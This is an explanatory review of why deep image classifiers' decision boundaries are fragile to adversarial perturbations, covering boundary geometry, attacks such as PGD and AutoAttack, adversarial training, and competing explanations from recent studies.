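# Why the decision boundaries of deep networks are fragile, and what an answer would mean for building robust models

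## What is a decision boundary, and when is it fragile?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Since about 2012, most good classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose adjustable numbers (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. These networks do very well on ordinary pictures, but they can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a slightly altered copy that no person could tell from the original. Researchers have known this since 2013 and still disagree about the cause.

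Much of the disagreement is about geometry. A picture is a list of numbers, so it is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. The small colour pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so their space has 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, each with one label. The problem is that almost every ordinary picture lies very close to the edge of its region.

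### Scores and the boundary

A classifier with k classes computes k scores for an input x, called logits and written f_1(x) to f_k(x), and its answer is the class with the highest score. Networks usually convert the logits into probabilities, which doesn't change their order. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs at which f_i(x) = f_j(x). A tie between the third and fourth scores doesn't affect the answer, so "the decision boundary" without qualification means the inputs at which the two highest scores are equal.

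A toy case shows how to measure the distance to it. Take two classes and "pictures" of only two pixels, x1 and x2, with scores

f_1(x) = 2·x1 + 3·x2 − 4 and f_2(x) = −x1 − x2 + 6.

The difference between the scores is 3·x1 + 4·x2 − 10, which has the form w·x + b with w = (3, 4) and b = −10. The boundary is the straight line where this difference equals zero. The input (4, 2) scores 10 for class 1 and 0 for class 2. Its distance to the line is |w·x + b| / ||w||, where ||w|| is the length of w, so the distance is 10 / 5 = 2. The shortest path to the line is a step of (−1.2, −1.6), in the direction opposite to w. It ends at (2.8, 0.4), where both scores are 2.8, and any longer step in that direction changes the prediction to class 2.

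The gap between the scores does not by itself give the distance to the boundary. Multiplying both scores by 100 raises the gap at (4, 2) from 10 to 1,000, but the line is still 2 away. A network can therefore be extremely confident about a picture very close to the boundary.

With more classes, the same calculation gives a distance for each rival class, and the smallest of these is the distance to the decision boundary. Real networks have curved boundaries, for which no such formula exists. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore treats the boundary as flat, computes the step needed to reach it from the current point, takes that step, and repeats the process until the label changes. The route it finds may not be the shortest, so the result is an upper limit on the true distance. Practically every distance measured on a large network is also an upper limit.

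### How big is a small change?

Distance also depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change. The L2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many pixels change. In the toy case, the L2 distance was 2. Under L-infinity, both pixels can change by the full amount, so the distance is 10 / (3 + 4), or about 1.43.

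Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows every value to shift by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. Each shift is small, but all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture can shift at once. If they all move the full 8 steps, the change has an L2 length of about 1.74 (with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1).

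Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, set the limits on image changes at 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) still used these limits, and drew on 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the 8/255 leaderboard alone. The limits are conventions, which the field chose so that the true label should survive any change within them. Croce and colleagues point out that resisting such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. For example, a slight rotation or colour shift can be large in both norms but trivial to a person.

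A decision boundary is fragile at an input when a change too small to alter how a person would label the picture can move the input across the boundary. Being close to the boundary is not enough, because some inputs ought to be close to it. A scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8, for example, ought to lie near the boundary between those classes, since people hesitate over it too.

### Errors, chosen and unchosen

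A classifier's error set E contains every input it gets wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this set to describe two sorts of failure. A corruption is a change that nobody chose to mislead the model, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Robustness to a corruption is the probability that a randomly corrupted picture falls outside E. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone has computed to make the model err while a person would still give the original label, and the changed picture is an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness at size ε is the probability that an ordinary picture lies further than ε from the nearest point of E.

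For a correctly classified picture, the nearest error lies just across the boundary, so the distance to E equals the distance to the boundary. If the model already misclassifies the picture, the distance to E is zero, however far away the boundary is. Both definitions assume that the change does not alter the true label, which is a safe assumption for changes of size 8/255 but less so for heavy noise.

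Three accuracies follow, and most of the evidence on fragility comes in terms of them.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the model classifies correctly.
- Corruption accuracy is the share it gets right after corruption, averaged over kinds and severities of corruption.
- Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under the worst change within a stated size.

Robust accuracy is much harder to measure than corruption accuracy because it depends on the worst case rather than an average. A picture counts as an error if the network misclassifies even one point within the permitted range, and that range has thousands of dimensions. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and infeasible in practice at scale. Researchers instead run a search for errors, called an attack, and report the share of pictures for which it finds none.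 This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better search could find errors that the attack missed.

### Searching for an error

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. It needs a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The search starts from a random point within the permitted distance of the picture and computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves every value a small step α in the harmful direction. If a value has strayed beyond the limit, it goes back to the limit (this is the "projection"), and the cycle repeats:

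x(t+1) = Project[ x(t) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) ].

Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. They found many separate peaks in the loss, all of roughly the same height, which suggests that PGD is unlikely to get stuck on a poor answer. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

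PGD can fail, which makes a model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces the problem partly to the fixed step size and partly to the usual loss. When a network's scores are very large, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to 0, so PGD has no slope to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's answers, let PGD find far more errors. As in the toy example, the scores had grown without moving the boundary.

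Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a row, each on the pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth queries the model without using gradients, so it can still work when the gradient has vanished. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Evidence that a method has pushed the boundary outwards therefore depends on how thorough the search for perturbations was, and many claims from before 2020 rest on weak searches.

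Adversarial training uses the same search to train the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues instead take the worst loss within the permitted range for each picture and minimise the average of these losses. At each step, PGD perturbs the current batch of pictures to raise the loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures, with their original labels. This raises robust accuracy substantially but usually lowers clean accuracy.

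### How the fragility came to light

Spammers were evading simple filters long before this, and researchers had studied evasion for classifiers with flat or otherwise convenient boundaries. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published at a 2013 conference) extended this work to any classifier whose score has a gradient. Its main target was software that separates malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to break the file, so the attack only added keywords. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier.

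Neural networks seemed much more robust, in good part because their scores were nearly flat over large regions and the search stopped after a few steps. When the team added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, the search continued further and the networks let more malicious files through. This result came seven years before AutoAttack.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in large image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They took randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a chosen wrong label. AlexNet labelled every altered picture shown in the paper "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness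 steps.

Random noise did much less harm than computed perturbations. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the pictures hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still labeled correctly. Computed perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%. Perturbations computed against one network also fooled others, an effect called transfer that any explanation of the fragility has to account for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit collection, computed perturbations against one, and scaled them up to a standard deviation of 0.1. The other network then misread 43% of the pictures, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

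The result surprised people because they had assumed that a small enough change to a correctly classified picture would not change its class. It was also hard to reconcile with the networks' success, since practically every test picture had errors close to it, yet the networks seldom misclassified the test pictures themselves. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the errors are extremely rare but scattered everywhere, much as the rational numbers are among the reals, though they said they had no deep understanding of it.

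### Why it still matters

A case from September 2026 shows the practical risks of a perception error whose cause is known. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a group under Sara Rampazzi found that repeated patterns such as stripes mislead stereo cameras, which many robots and vehicles use to judge distance. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger braking. A striped fence can have the same effect without an attacker.

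The parallel with classification is loose because this is depth estimation, but the mechanism is clear. A stereo system finds depth by matching each point in the left picture to a point in the right one. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains that when a pattern repeats, a match shifted by one whole repeat fits about as well as the true match, so several depths are nearly tied. Repetition alone is not always enough to cause a large error; a plainly repeated patch in that work gave 7.1 metres for a true 7. Rampazzi's team found the weakness in conventional algorithms as well as in AI models. Because they knew where it came from, they could change the matching step itself, "instead of just adding more data on it", as Rampazzi put it.

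There is still no agreed explanation of why an image classifier's decision boundary lies where it does. The first explanations of adversarial examples blamed nonlinearity and overfitting. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) disputed these in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and blamed the networks' linear behaviour instead. Twelve years later, Paiton and colleagues were still comparing new measurements of the boundary with a list of competing theories.

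That leaves people who build robust models without a principle to work from. Adversarial training requires them to specify in advance which perturbations the model should withstand, and Ford and colleagues note that the resulting models remain sensitive to perturbations only slightly larger than those. The method does not show what in the data, the network or the training put the boundary so close to the inputs, and builders would need to know that to move it for perturbations nobody has specified.

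## What would count as an explanation of the fragility?

The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes numerous hypotheses about the cause of the fragility, many of which fail to generalise, while the rest often conflict with each other. This is partly because nobody can check a claim about the boundary at every input near a picture. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) suspect that researchers therefore tend to leave their guesses about causes to the discussion sections of papers on other subjects.

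We can sort the candidate explanations using a list of facts that any explanation must fit and some tests that are harder to pass.

### The facts to fit

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tabulates six phenomena that an explanation should cover. The list below contains those six, plus one about human vision from the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020).

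- Adversarial examples exist for practically every neural network.
- The perturbations are tiny and look like fine-grained noise. A perturbation that turns "dog" into "truck" doesn't look like a faint truck.
- Perturbations transfer between networks that researchers trained separately.
- Adversarial training works, but it is expensive. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues put the computation at up to fifty times that of ordinary training, and clean accuracy usually falls.
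- Adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret. More of their neurons respond to things that a person could name.
- A network can learn from adversarial images with the wrong labels. If it trains only on perturbed pictures, each with the false label that the perturbation produced, it still classifies many ordinary pictures correctly.
- People are mostly not fooled, and yet they recognise objects accurately.

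Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also stress that adversarial examples are easy to compute and similar from picture to picture. A single "universal" perturbation can make a network misclassify most of the pictures it is added to. The researchers take this as a sign that adversarial examples reflect how a network makes decisions in general, rather than being isolated loopholes.

Several rival accounts can fit the list, so fitting it is fairly weak evidence for any one of them. Transfer alone, for example, can't decide between three accounts that all explain it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute it to geometry, because the shortest paths to the boundary point in similar directions in different networks. If networks instead rely on real but fragile patterns in the data, then two networks with the same data will learn the same patterns, and transfer follows. Gorton and Lewis favour superposition,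 which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. On this account, similar training data lead to similar overlaps and so to shared weaknesses.

Other facts distinguish better between the candidate explanations. One old idea is that networks are too linear, so many small changes to pixels add up to a large change in the scores. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this does not easily explain why PGD, which takes many small steps, beats attacks that take a single large one. The gradient of a perfectly linear function is the same everywhere, so recomputing it after each step would gain nothing.

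Human vision may be the most informative evidence. If people resist small perturbations, then any argument that every accurate classifier must be fragile is wrong, or at least doesn't apply to people. But the evidence that people resist them is weaker than it looks, because the perturbations were designed to fool networks, and nobody can compute the gradients needed to design them for a person in the same way.

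### Tests that are harder to pass

Predicting a number for a network that nobody has examined is much harder than fitting a story to known facts, and most accounts predict only the direction of an effect. Salvatore and colleagues, for example, study a network's perceptual manifold for a class, the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence. They predicted that networks whose manifolds have more dimensions would be less robust, and found this trend across 18 networks. They acknowledge that the dimension alone isn't enough to calculate how far an input lies from the manifold. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to a numerical prediction, though in very small artificial networks. They calculated the best perturbation from how the features overlapped, and PGD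 found almost the same one.

Another test is whether fragility changes when someone changes the supposed cause. Researchers who work on defences often name a cause, design a defence that reduces it, see robust accuracy rise, and credit the cause. But the defence may have worked for some other reason. Li and colleagues therefore ask researchers to also make the supposed cause worse and check that robustness falls. This is the most explicit standard proposed in this earlier work, and they note that studies of defences often leave out the second experiment.

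Gorton and Lewis try a different kind of reversal, making a network more robust through adversarial training and then checking whether superposition falls. This is weaker evidence that superposition causes fragility, because the fall could be a side effect of the training. Adversarial training also takes longer and usually lowers clean accuracy, and nobody thinks either of these makes a network robust. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis also changed superposition and measured robustness. They couldn't do this in ResNet18, a real image network, because they had no way to set superposition directly.

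It also matters whether a proposed cause is sufficient or necessary. A cause is sufficient if it makes a network fragile on its own, and necessary if no network is fragile without it. Many causes are neither, and only make the fragility worse. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as "sufficient (though not necessary)", so removing it entirely could still leave a network fragile for some other reason. Papers in this field sometimes claim more in the title than in the text. Gorton and Lewis's title equates adversarial examples with superposition, but they say in the text that their results are compatible with several causes.

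A further test of an explanation is whether it also covers corruptions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that adversarial training narrows the gap between clean accuracy and corruption accuracy, but that networks trained against large perturbations still do poorly on corruption benchmarks. An explanation that covers only worst-case perturbations could be correct but incomplete. We would still need to know why protection against one kind of failure carries over to the other, but only partly.

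An explanation can be true but of little use to someone building robust models. If the cause is simply the number of pixels, they can't do much about it. Salvatore and colleagues argue that their own account is more useful because training can change the dimension of a perceptual manifold, while the dimension of the input space is fixed and that of natural images is already low. So far, though, this change has happened only as a by-product. None of the 18 networks had a training objective that aimed to reduce the manifold's dimension.

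### Adversarial training changes several things at once

Researchers often look for the cause by comparing robust networks with ordinary ones. Nearly all the robust networks in these comparisons come from adversarial training, which changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change makes the networks robust.

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 illustrate this:

- Paiton and colleagues measured curvature, which is how strongly the decision boundary bends. In CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as moving it further from the pictures.
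- Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of perceptual manifolds. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. In the most robust networks it was about 250.
- Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition in versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They used an indirect measure, the error that remains when a second network tries to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a few features at a time. This error was lower in the more robust versions, which suggests less superposition.

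These studies used different networks, and none measured all three of curvature, manifold dimension and superposition. The claim that all three fall together is therefore an inference from comparing the studies. It seems fairly safe, since each fell after the same kind of training.

Suppose that only flattening the boundary makes a network robust, and the other two changes are side effects. More effective adversarial training would then produce flatter boundaries, higher robust accuracy and manifolds of lower dimension. A plot of robust accuracy against manifold dimension would slope downwards, as it does in Salvatore and colleagues' data, even though dimension had no effect on robustness. The plot would look the same if superposition were the cause. Adding another hundred adversarially trained networks would estimate the correlation more precisely, but it wouldn't show which of the three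 changes was responsible.

To find out, someone would have to change one of the three and hold the others fixed. The closest work is on curvature. A survey by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describes methods that penalise curvature directly during ordinary training, without adversarial examples, and reach robustness comparable to that of adversarial training. This is better evidence than a correlation, and it gives builders a method they can use. But a penalty on curvature could also reduce superposition or the dimension of the manifolds, so an experimenter would need to measure those as well. The survey also points out a conceptual problem, which is that a curved boundary isn't necessarily easier to cross than a flat one, because what matters is how far away it is.

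Gorton and Lewis's toy models offer a further hint that fragility has more than one cause. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others. That may be right, but the same result would appear if adversarial training also helped in some way unrelated to superposition.

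### Six hypotheses under controlled conditions

Li and colleagues tested six hypotheses by changing one factor at a time. In every test they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full permitted amount in a single step. They chose this weak attack because a strong one might have lowered every network's accuracy so much that the differences between networks disappeared.

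The first experiment tested whether linearity causes the errors. It trained small networks on handwritten digits with varying amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that was assumed to weaken the linear part of the model. Under attack, the networks' accuracy curves kept crossing, so the experiment didn't show that linearity causes the errors. The confidence curves were clearly separate, and linearity was associated with high confidence in wrong answers. It is debatable whether this tests linearity at all, because weight decay may have only shrunk the networks' scores, which lowers confidence without moving the boundary.

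Another suspected cause was the rule that a network's probabilities must add up to 1. Under this rule, a network can't output "don't know", so ruling out some classes raises its confidence in the rest. Li and colleagues replaced the usual output with one that gives each class its own separate probability. Confidence under attack fell, but accuracy improved only against perturbations smaller than 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and was worse against larger ones.

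They then removed both suspected causes together, using final layers that score each class by how closely a picture's features resemble stored patterns. Accuracy under attack levelled off well above that of a standard final layer, and confidence kept falling. This looks like the most useful result for someone building a robust model, but it also most needs testing with a stronger attack. Such scores flatten out far from the stored patterns, and a gradient attack can miss errors where the scores are flat.

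The fourth hypothesis concerned training pictures that sit in odd places. Networks tend to join all the pictures of a class into one connected region, so such a picture may force the network to build a thin "bridge" to it through uncertain territory. Li and colleagues trained ten shallow networks on CIFAR-10 and picked out the training pictures that all ten got wrong. A deeper network trained without these pictures did better under attack and slightly worse on clean pictures. As a control, they trained a network after removing the same number of pictures at random. They regard this as only indirect support because nobody has located a bridge.

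Robustness also fell as the number of classes rose from two digits to all ten, even when the total number of training pictures stayed at 10,000.

Li and colleagues' last experiment came closest to meeting their own standard, because it varied the supposed cause in both directions. They hypothesized that robustness depends on how far apart the classes are, relative to the spread of pictures within each class. To test this, they built three collections, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training pictures per class, and trained the same kind of network on each. The middle case used 11 ordinary ImageNet categories. In the hard case, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs, so two pictures in different classes could be nearly identical. The easy case used random pixels, with each class limited to its own band of brightness. As they had predicted, robustness was lowest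 for the styles and highest for the bands, and robustness for the bands fell when they made the bands overlap.

Li and colleagues conclude that geometric factors, such as the spacing of the classes, are the more direct causes, while statistical ones mainly raise the network's confidence in its errors. The experiments give this some support, but they use a weak attack, FGSM, and can only show that a network resists that attack. The spacing of classes also can't fully explain the fragility for photographs. The distance between pictures of dogs and pictures of trucks is already much greater than the length of the perturbation that turns one label into the other, so a boundary could lie well away from both, but ordinary training doesn't put it there.

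A more precise version of the last experiment would need better data. Li and colleagues suggest a generator that could produce realistic classes at any chosen spacing. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) makes the related complaint that photographs are too poorly controlled for precise experiments on causes. Artificial data can be controlled exactly, but people can't do one well-known artificial task, telling apart points on high-dimensional spheres, so there is no human performance to compare with.

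## How close is the boundary to ordinary images, and what shape does it have?

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that a classifier's errors lie in scattered, low-probability "pockets" that random noise hardly ever hits. On this view, the classifier works nearly everywhere, and a builder could hope to fix the many small, separate regions where it fails.

The rarity of errors under random noise is weak evidence for pockets, though. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so random noise moves an image only slightly towards the boundary, even if the boundary is flat and close by. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, put the distance to the boundary along a random direction at roughly √d times the shortest distance, where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072, so the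 random-direction distance is about 55 times the shortest one.

Their review also covers an attacker who can search freely within m randomly chosen dimensions. The factor then falls to roughly √(d/m), which is about 3.2 for 300 of the 3,072 dimensions. An attacker restricted to a random tenth of the dimensions can therefore still find small perturbations, which would be surprising if the errors were confined to a few isolated spots.

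### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues tested the idea of pockets directly. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, ten per class, all of which their networks classified correctly. For each picture x they searched for the shortest change δ that produces a wrong label, by minimising

1 / L(x + δ) + κ · ||δ||,

where L is the loss, ||δ|| is the L2 length of the change, and κ sets the balance between the two. They then repeated the search with the condition that the new change be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions for every picture.

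The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one after a step of each length along the first and tenth directions.

| L2 length of step | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
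| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A step of 0.5, the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, along any of the ten directions fools the ordinary network on every picture. A single flat boundary couldn't do this, because a step perpendicular to the shortest path runs parallel to the boundary. Nine flat boundaries, one for each rival class, could account for at most nine directions. The boundary must bend or fold around the picture to be within reach in 50 directions.

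To test whether the 50 nearby errors were in separate pockets, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions between the ones they had found and located the boundary along each. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they included more dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. The boundary was only occasionally much further away between the original directions than along them. This is good evidence that the errors are not isolated, at least for CIFAR-10. They can still be rare, because random noise has only about 13% of its length in any given 50 of the 3,072 dimensions.

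Paiton and colleagues left out directions in which the boundary lay beyond the permitted pixel values, which could be up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network. The boundary may well be further away in those directions. A hundred samples also can't cover a 50-dimensional space, so the study could have missed narrow gaps.

The results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are less clear than the paper suggests when it calls them "largely consistent". A step of length 2 along the first direction cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 1.8%, but the same step along the tenth left it at 93.6%. On CIFAR-10, a step that had the same effect along the first direction cut accuracy to 10.5% along the tenth. For most digits, the search also found fewer than 30 directions. Part of the reason may be that most pixels in a digit are already fully black or white, so each can change only one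 way, lighter or darker.

All these distances are upper limits, since a better search could only find a closer point on the boundary. This doesn't weaken the claim that the boundary is close. It matters more when comparing networks, because a search that works less well on adversarially trained networks would exaggerate how far the training had moved the boundary.

Paiton and colleagues also compared two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary and adversarial training. With ordinary training, the distance from images to the boundary was nearly the same for both. With adversarial training, the distance was greater for the larger network, but the difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. They conclude that the training method matters much more than architecture or test accuracy. This is plausible, but it rests on four networks,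 and both architectures belong to the same family.

Perturbations of similar length can differ in how much they change what a person sees. One of length 1.12 made a ship look like a car at first glance, while a horse with a perturbation of length 1.2 was still plainly a horse.

### Connected regions or cracks?

An isolated pocket would also be disconnected from the rest of its class's region. If a perturbed dog image that the network calls a truck sat in such a pocket, every path from it to ordinary truck images would leave the "truck" region.

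In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for routes between inputs with the same label that stay inside that label's region. They used CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Their method first tries a straight line between the two inputs. If the line leaves the region, the method moves the line's midpoint back inside and tries again on each half. They tested 1,000 pairs of ordinary pictures, 1,000 pairs in which one picture was an adversarial example, and 1,000 in which one was perturbed random noise. They found a route every time, usually an almost straight one, so the regions are connected. The regions also have an irregular shape, because a mixture of two ordinary pictures from a region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually didn't.

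*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for one class in a smaller test. Of the straight lines between correctly classified ship images, 89% stayed in the "ship" region, and paths of one or more such lines connected all the images.

A connected region could still have holes through it. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four pictures with the same label into a loop and tried to stretch a surface across it without leaving the region. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops across six ImageNet classifiers, including newer designs such as vision transformers. They worked at a resolution of about half a brightness step (out of 255) per pixel. When they tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole, it detected the hole at a radius of half a step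 or more and missed it at a quarter step or less. So large holes seem unlikely, but very thin ones remain possible.

Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, take almost the opposite view, arguing that a network's boundary surrounds every picture instead of following the border between classes, and that it is full of thin "cracks". They conjecture that the cracks have fewer dimensions than the input space and a total probability of zero. This would reconcile adversarial examples with the theory that a network's error on new pictures shrinks as its training set grows, since errors with zero probability don't affect the average error.

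Their main experiment used ten copies of a small digit classifier, which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They attacked one copy repeatedly with the same picture of a 1 and recorded the range of values each altered pixel took. Letting the pixels with the widest ranges vary within those ranges, and holding the others fixed, defined a box of possible pictures, from which they drew 1,000. In one box, built with FGSM, the attacked copy misread 91.5% of the pictures and the other nine copies misread none. In another, each of the ten copies misread between 48% and 97%.

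This shows that some errors are specific to one training run, but it doesn't show that they form cracks. Shu and colleagues held the other pixels fixed, so the boxes have fewer dimensions than the input space.

There is also a mathematical objection, because a standard network's scores change continuously with the pixel values. If a wrong class has strictly the highest score at some point, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball that extends around that point in every dimension and so has a volume above zero. The errors could still have zero probability if natural pictures fill no volume, but Shu and colleagues' theorem assumes a continuous distribution over all possible pixel values.

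### How the boundary bends

An arrow perpendicular to the boundary tilts as it moves along a curved part, and the more it tilts over a small step, the stronger the curvature in that direction. The rule that gives the tilt for every step is called the shape operator. The directions in which the boundary bends most extremely are the principal directions, and their curvatures are the principal curvatures. A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. On a sphere of radius r, they all equal 1/r.

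The sign of the curvature also matters. Suppose the nearest point on the boundary is at distance 1 from the picture. If the boundary is flat, a path at 45 degrees to the shortest one meets it after √2, or about 1.41. If the curvature is positive, the boundary curls around the picture, and the same path meets it sooner. If the curvature is negative, the boundary curls away, and the path meets it later or never.

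Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary near 1,000 pictures for two CIFAR-10 networks. Most were close to zero, and the rest were mostly negative. The boundary curved strongly in only a few directions, which were largely the same from picture to picture. The team computed these directions from 100 training pictures and found that the boundary near unseen pictures also curved strongly along them. The most strongly curved directions looked like small striped patches.

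The networks were much more sensitive to noise along the 200 most curved shared directions than to noise perpendicular to them. Adversarial perturbations had about 0.6 of their length in the subspace spanned by these directions, compared with 0.25 for random noise and 0.1 for the difference between two pictures. Curvature is therefore linked to fragility but does not fully account for it, since 0.6 of the length is only 36% of the squared length, and the other 64% lies outside the subspace.

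Paiton and colleagues found a similar pattern at boundary points near 50 pictures. Every point had both positive and negative curvatures, and in ordinary networks the average was usually negative. The boundary curved more strongly within the subspaces where it came closest to the picture than within random subspaces. Adversarial training flattened the boundary more near the pictures than far from them.

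Paiton and colleagues also tested earlier curvature formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known. One, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, was often wrong by several orders of magnitude. It does not scale the gradient to length 1, and neither does the formula printed in the 2017 work on classification regions. A version with the scaling had errors of exactly the size that one spurious zero among the curvatures would cause, which would hardly matter in 3,072 dimensions. The older measurements are therefore probably sound if the code included the scaling, but Paiton and colleagues note that this is difficult to verify.

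Curvature is also hard to define for many real networks. The common ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gives a boundary made of flat pieces that meet at creases. Paiton and colleagues trained their networks with a smoother unit instead, and the change had little effect on accuracy.

### One change that fools most pictures

Shared directions help explain universal perturbations. According to Fawzi and colleagues' review, a single barely visible perturbation can change a network's answer for nearly 80% of pictures not used to compute it. An adversarial perturbation computed for one picture works much less well on others. Universal perturbations also transfer well between architectures.

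Random noise has to be about ten times as large as a universal pattern to fool 90% of pictures. If the directions the boundary faces near different pictures were unrelated, a universal pattern could do no better than noise. The review gives two linked reasons why it does better. The shortest paths to the boundary from different pictures lie roughly in a subspace with few dimensions, so a step within it is likely to move many pictures towards the boundary at once. In some directions, the boundary also curves around most pictures, which brings it closer along those directions. The average curvature can still be negative, because a few directions of positive curvature among thousands barely affect it.

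Universal perturbations also tend to produce the same few wrong labels. In twelve perturbed photographs that the review reproduces, the network GoogLeNet assigned the labels "macaw", "African grey" and "Indian elephant" twice each. Fawzi and colleagues attribute this to a few classes that take up so much of the input space that most random inputs fall into them. Which classes these are depends on the network.

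This explains how one pattern can fool a network on many pictures, but not why training gives different pictures, and even different networks, the same weak directions.

### How much boundary there is

A boundary's total area also varies, depending on how much it folds. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate this area by scattering 100,000 random points over a region and counting how many lie within a tiny distance ε of the boundary. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 gives the volume of a thin layer around a smooth surface as about 2ε times the surface's area, so the count is roughly proportional to the boundary's area in the region. The correction terms depend on curvature and become negligible when ε is small.

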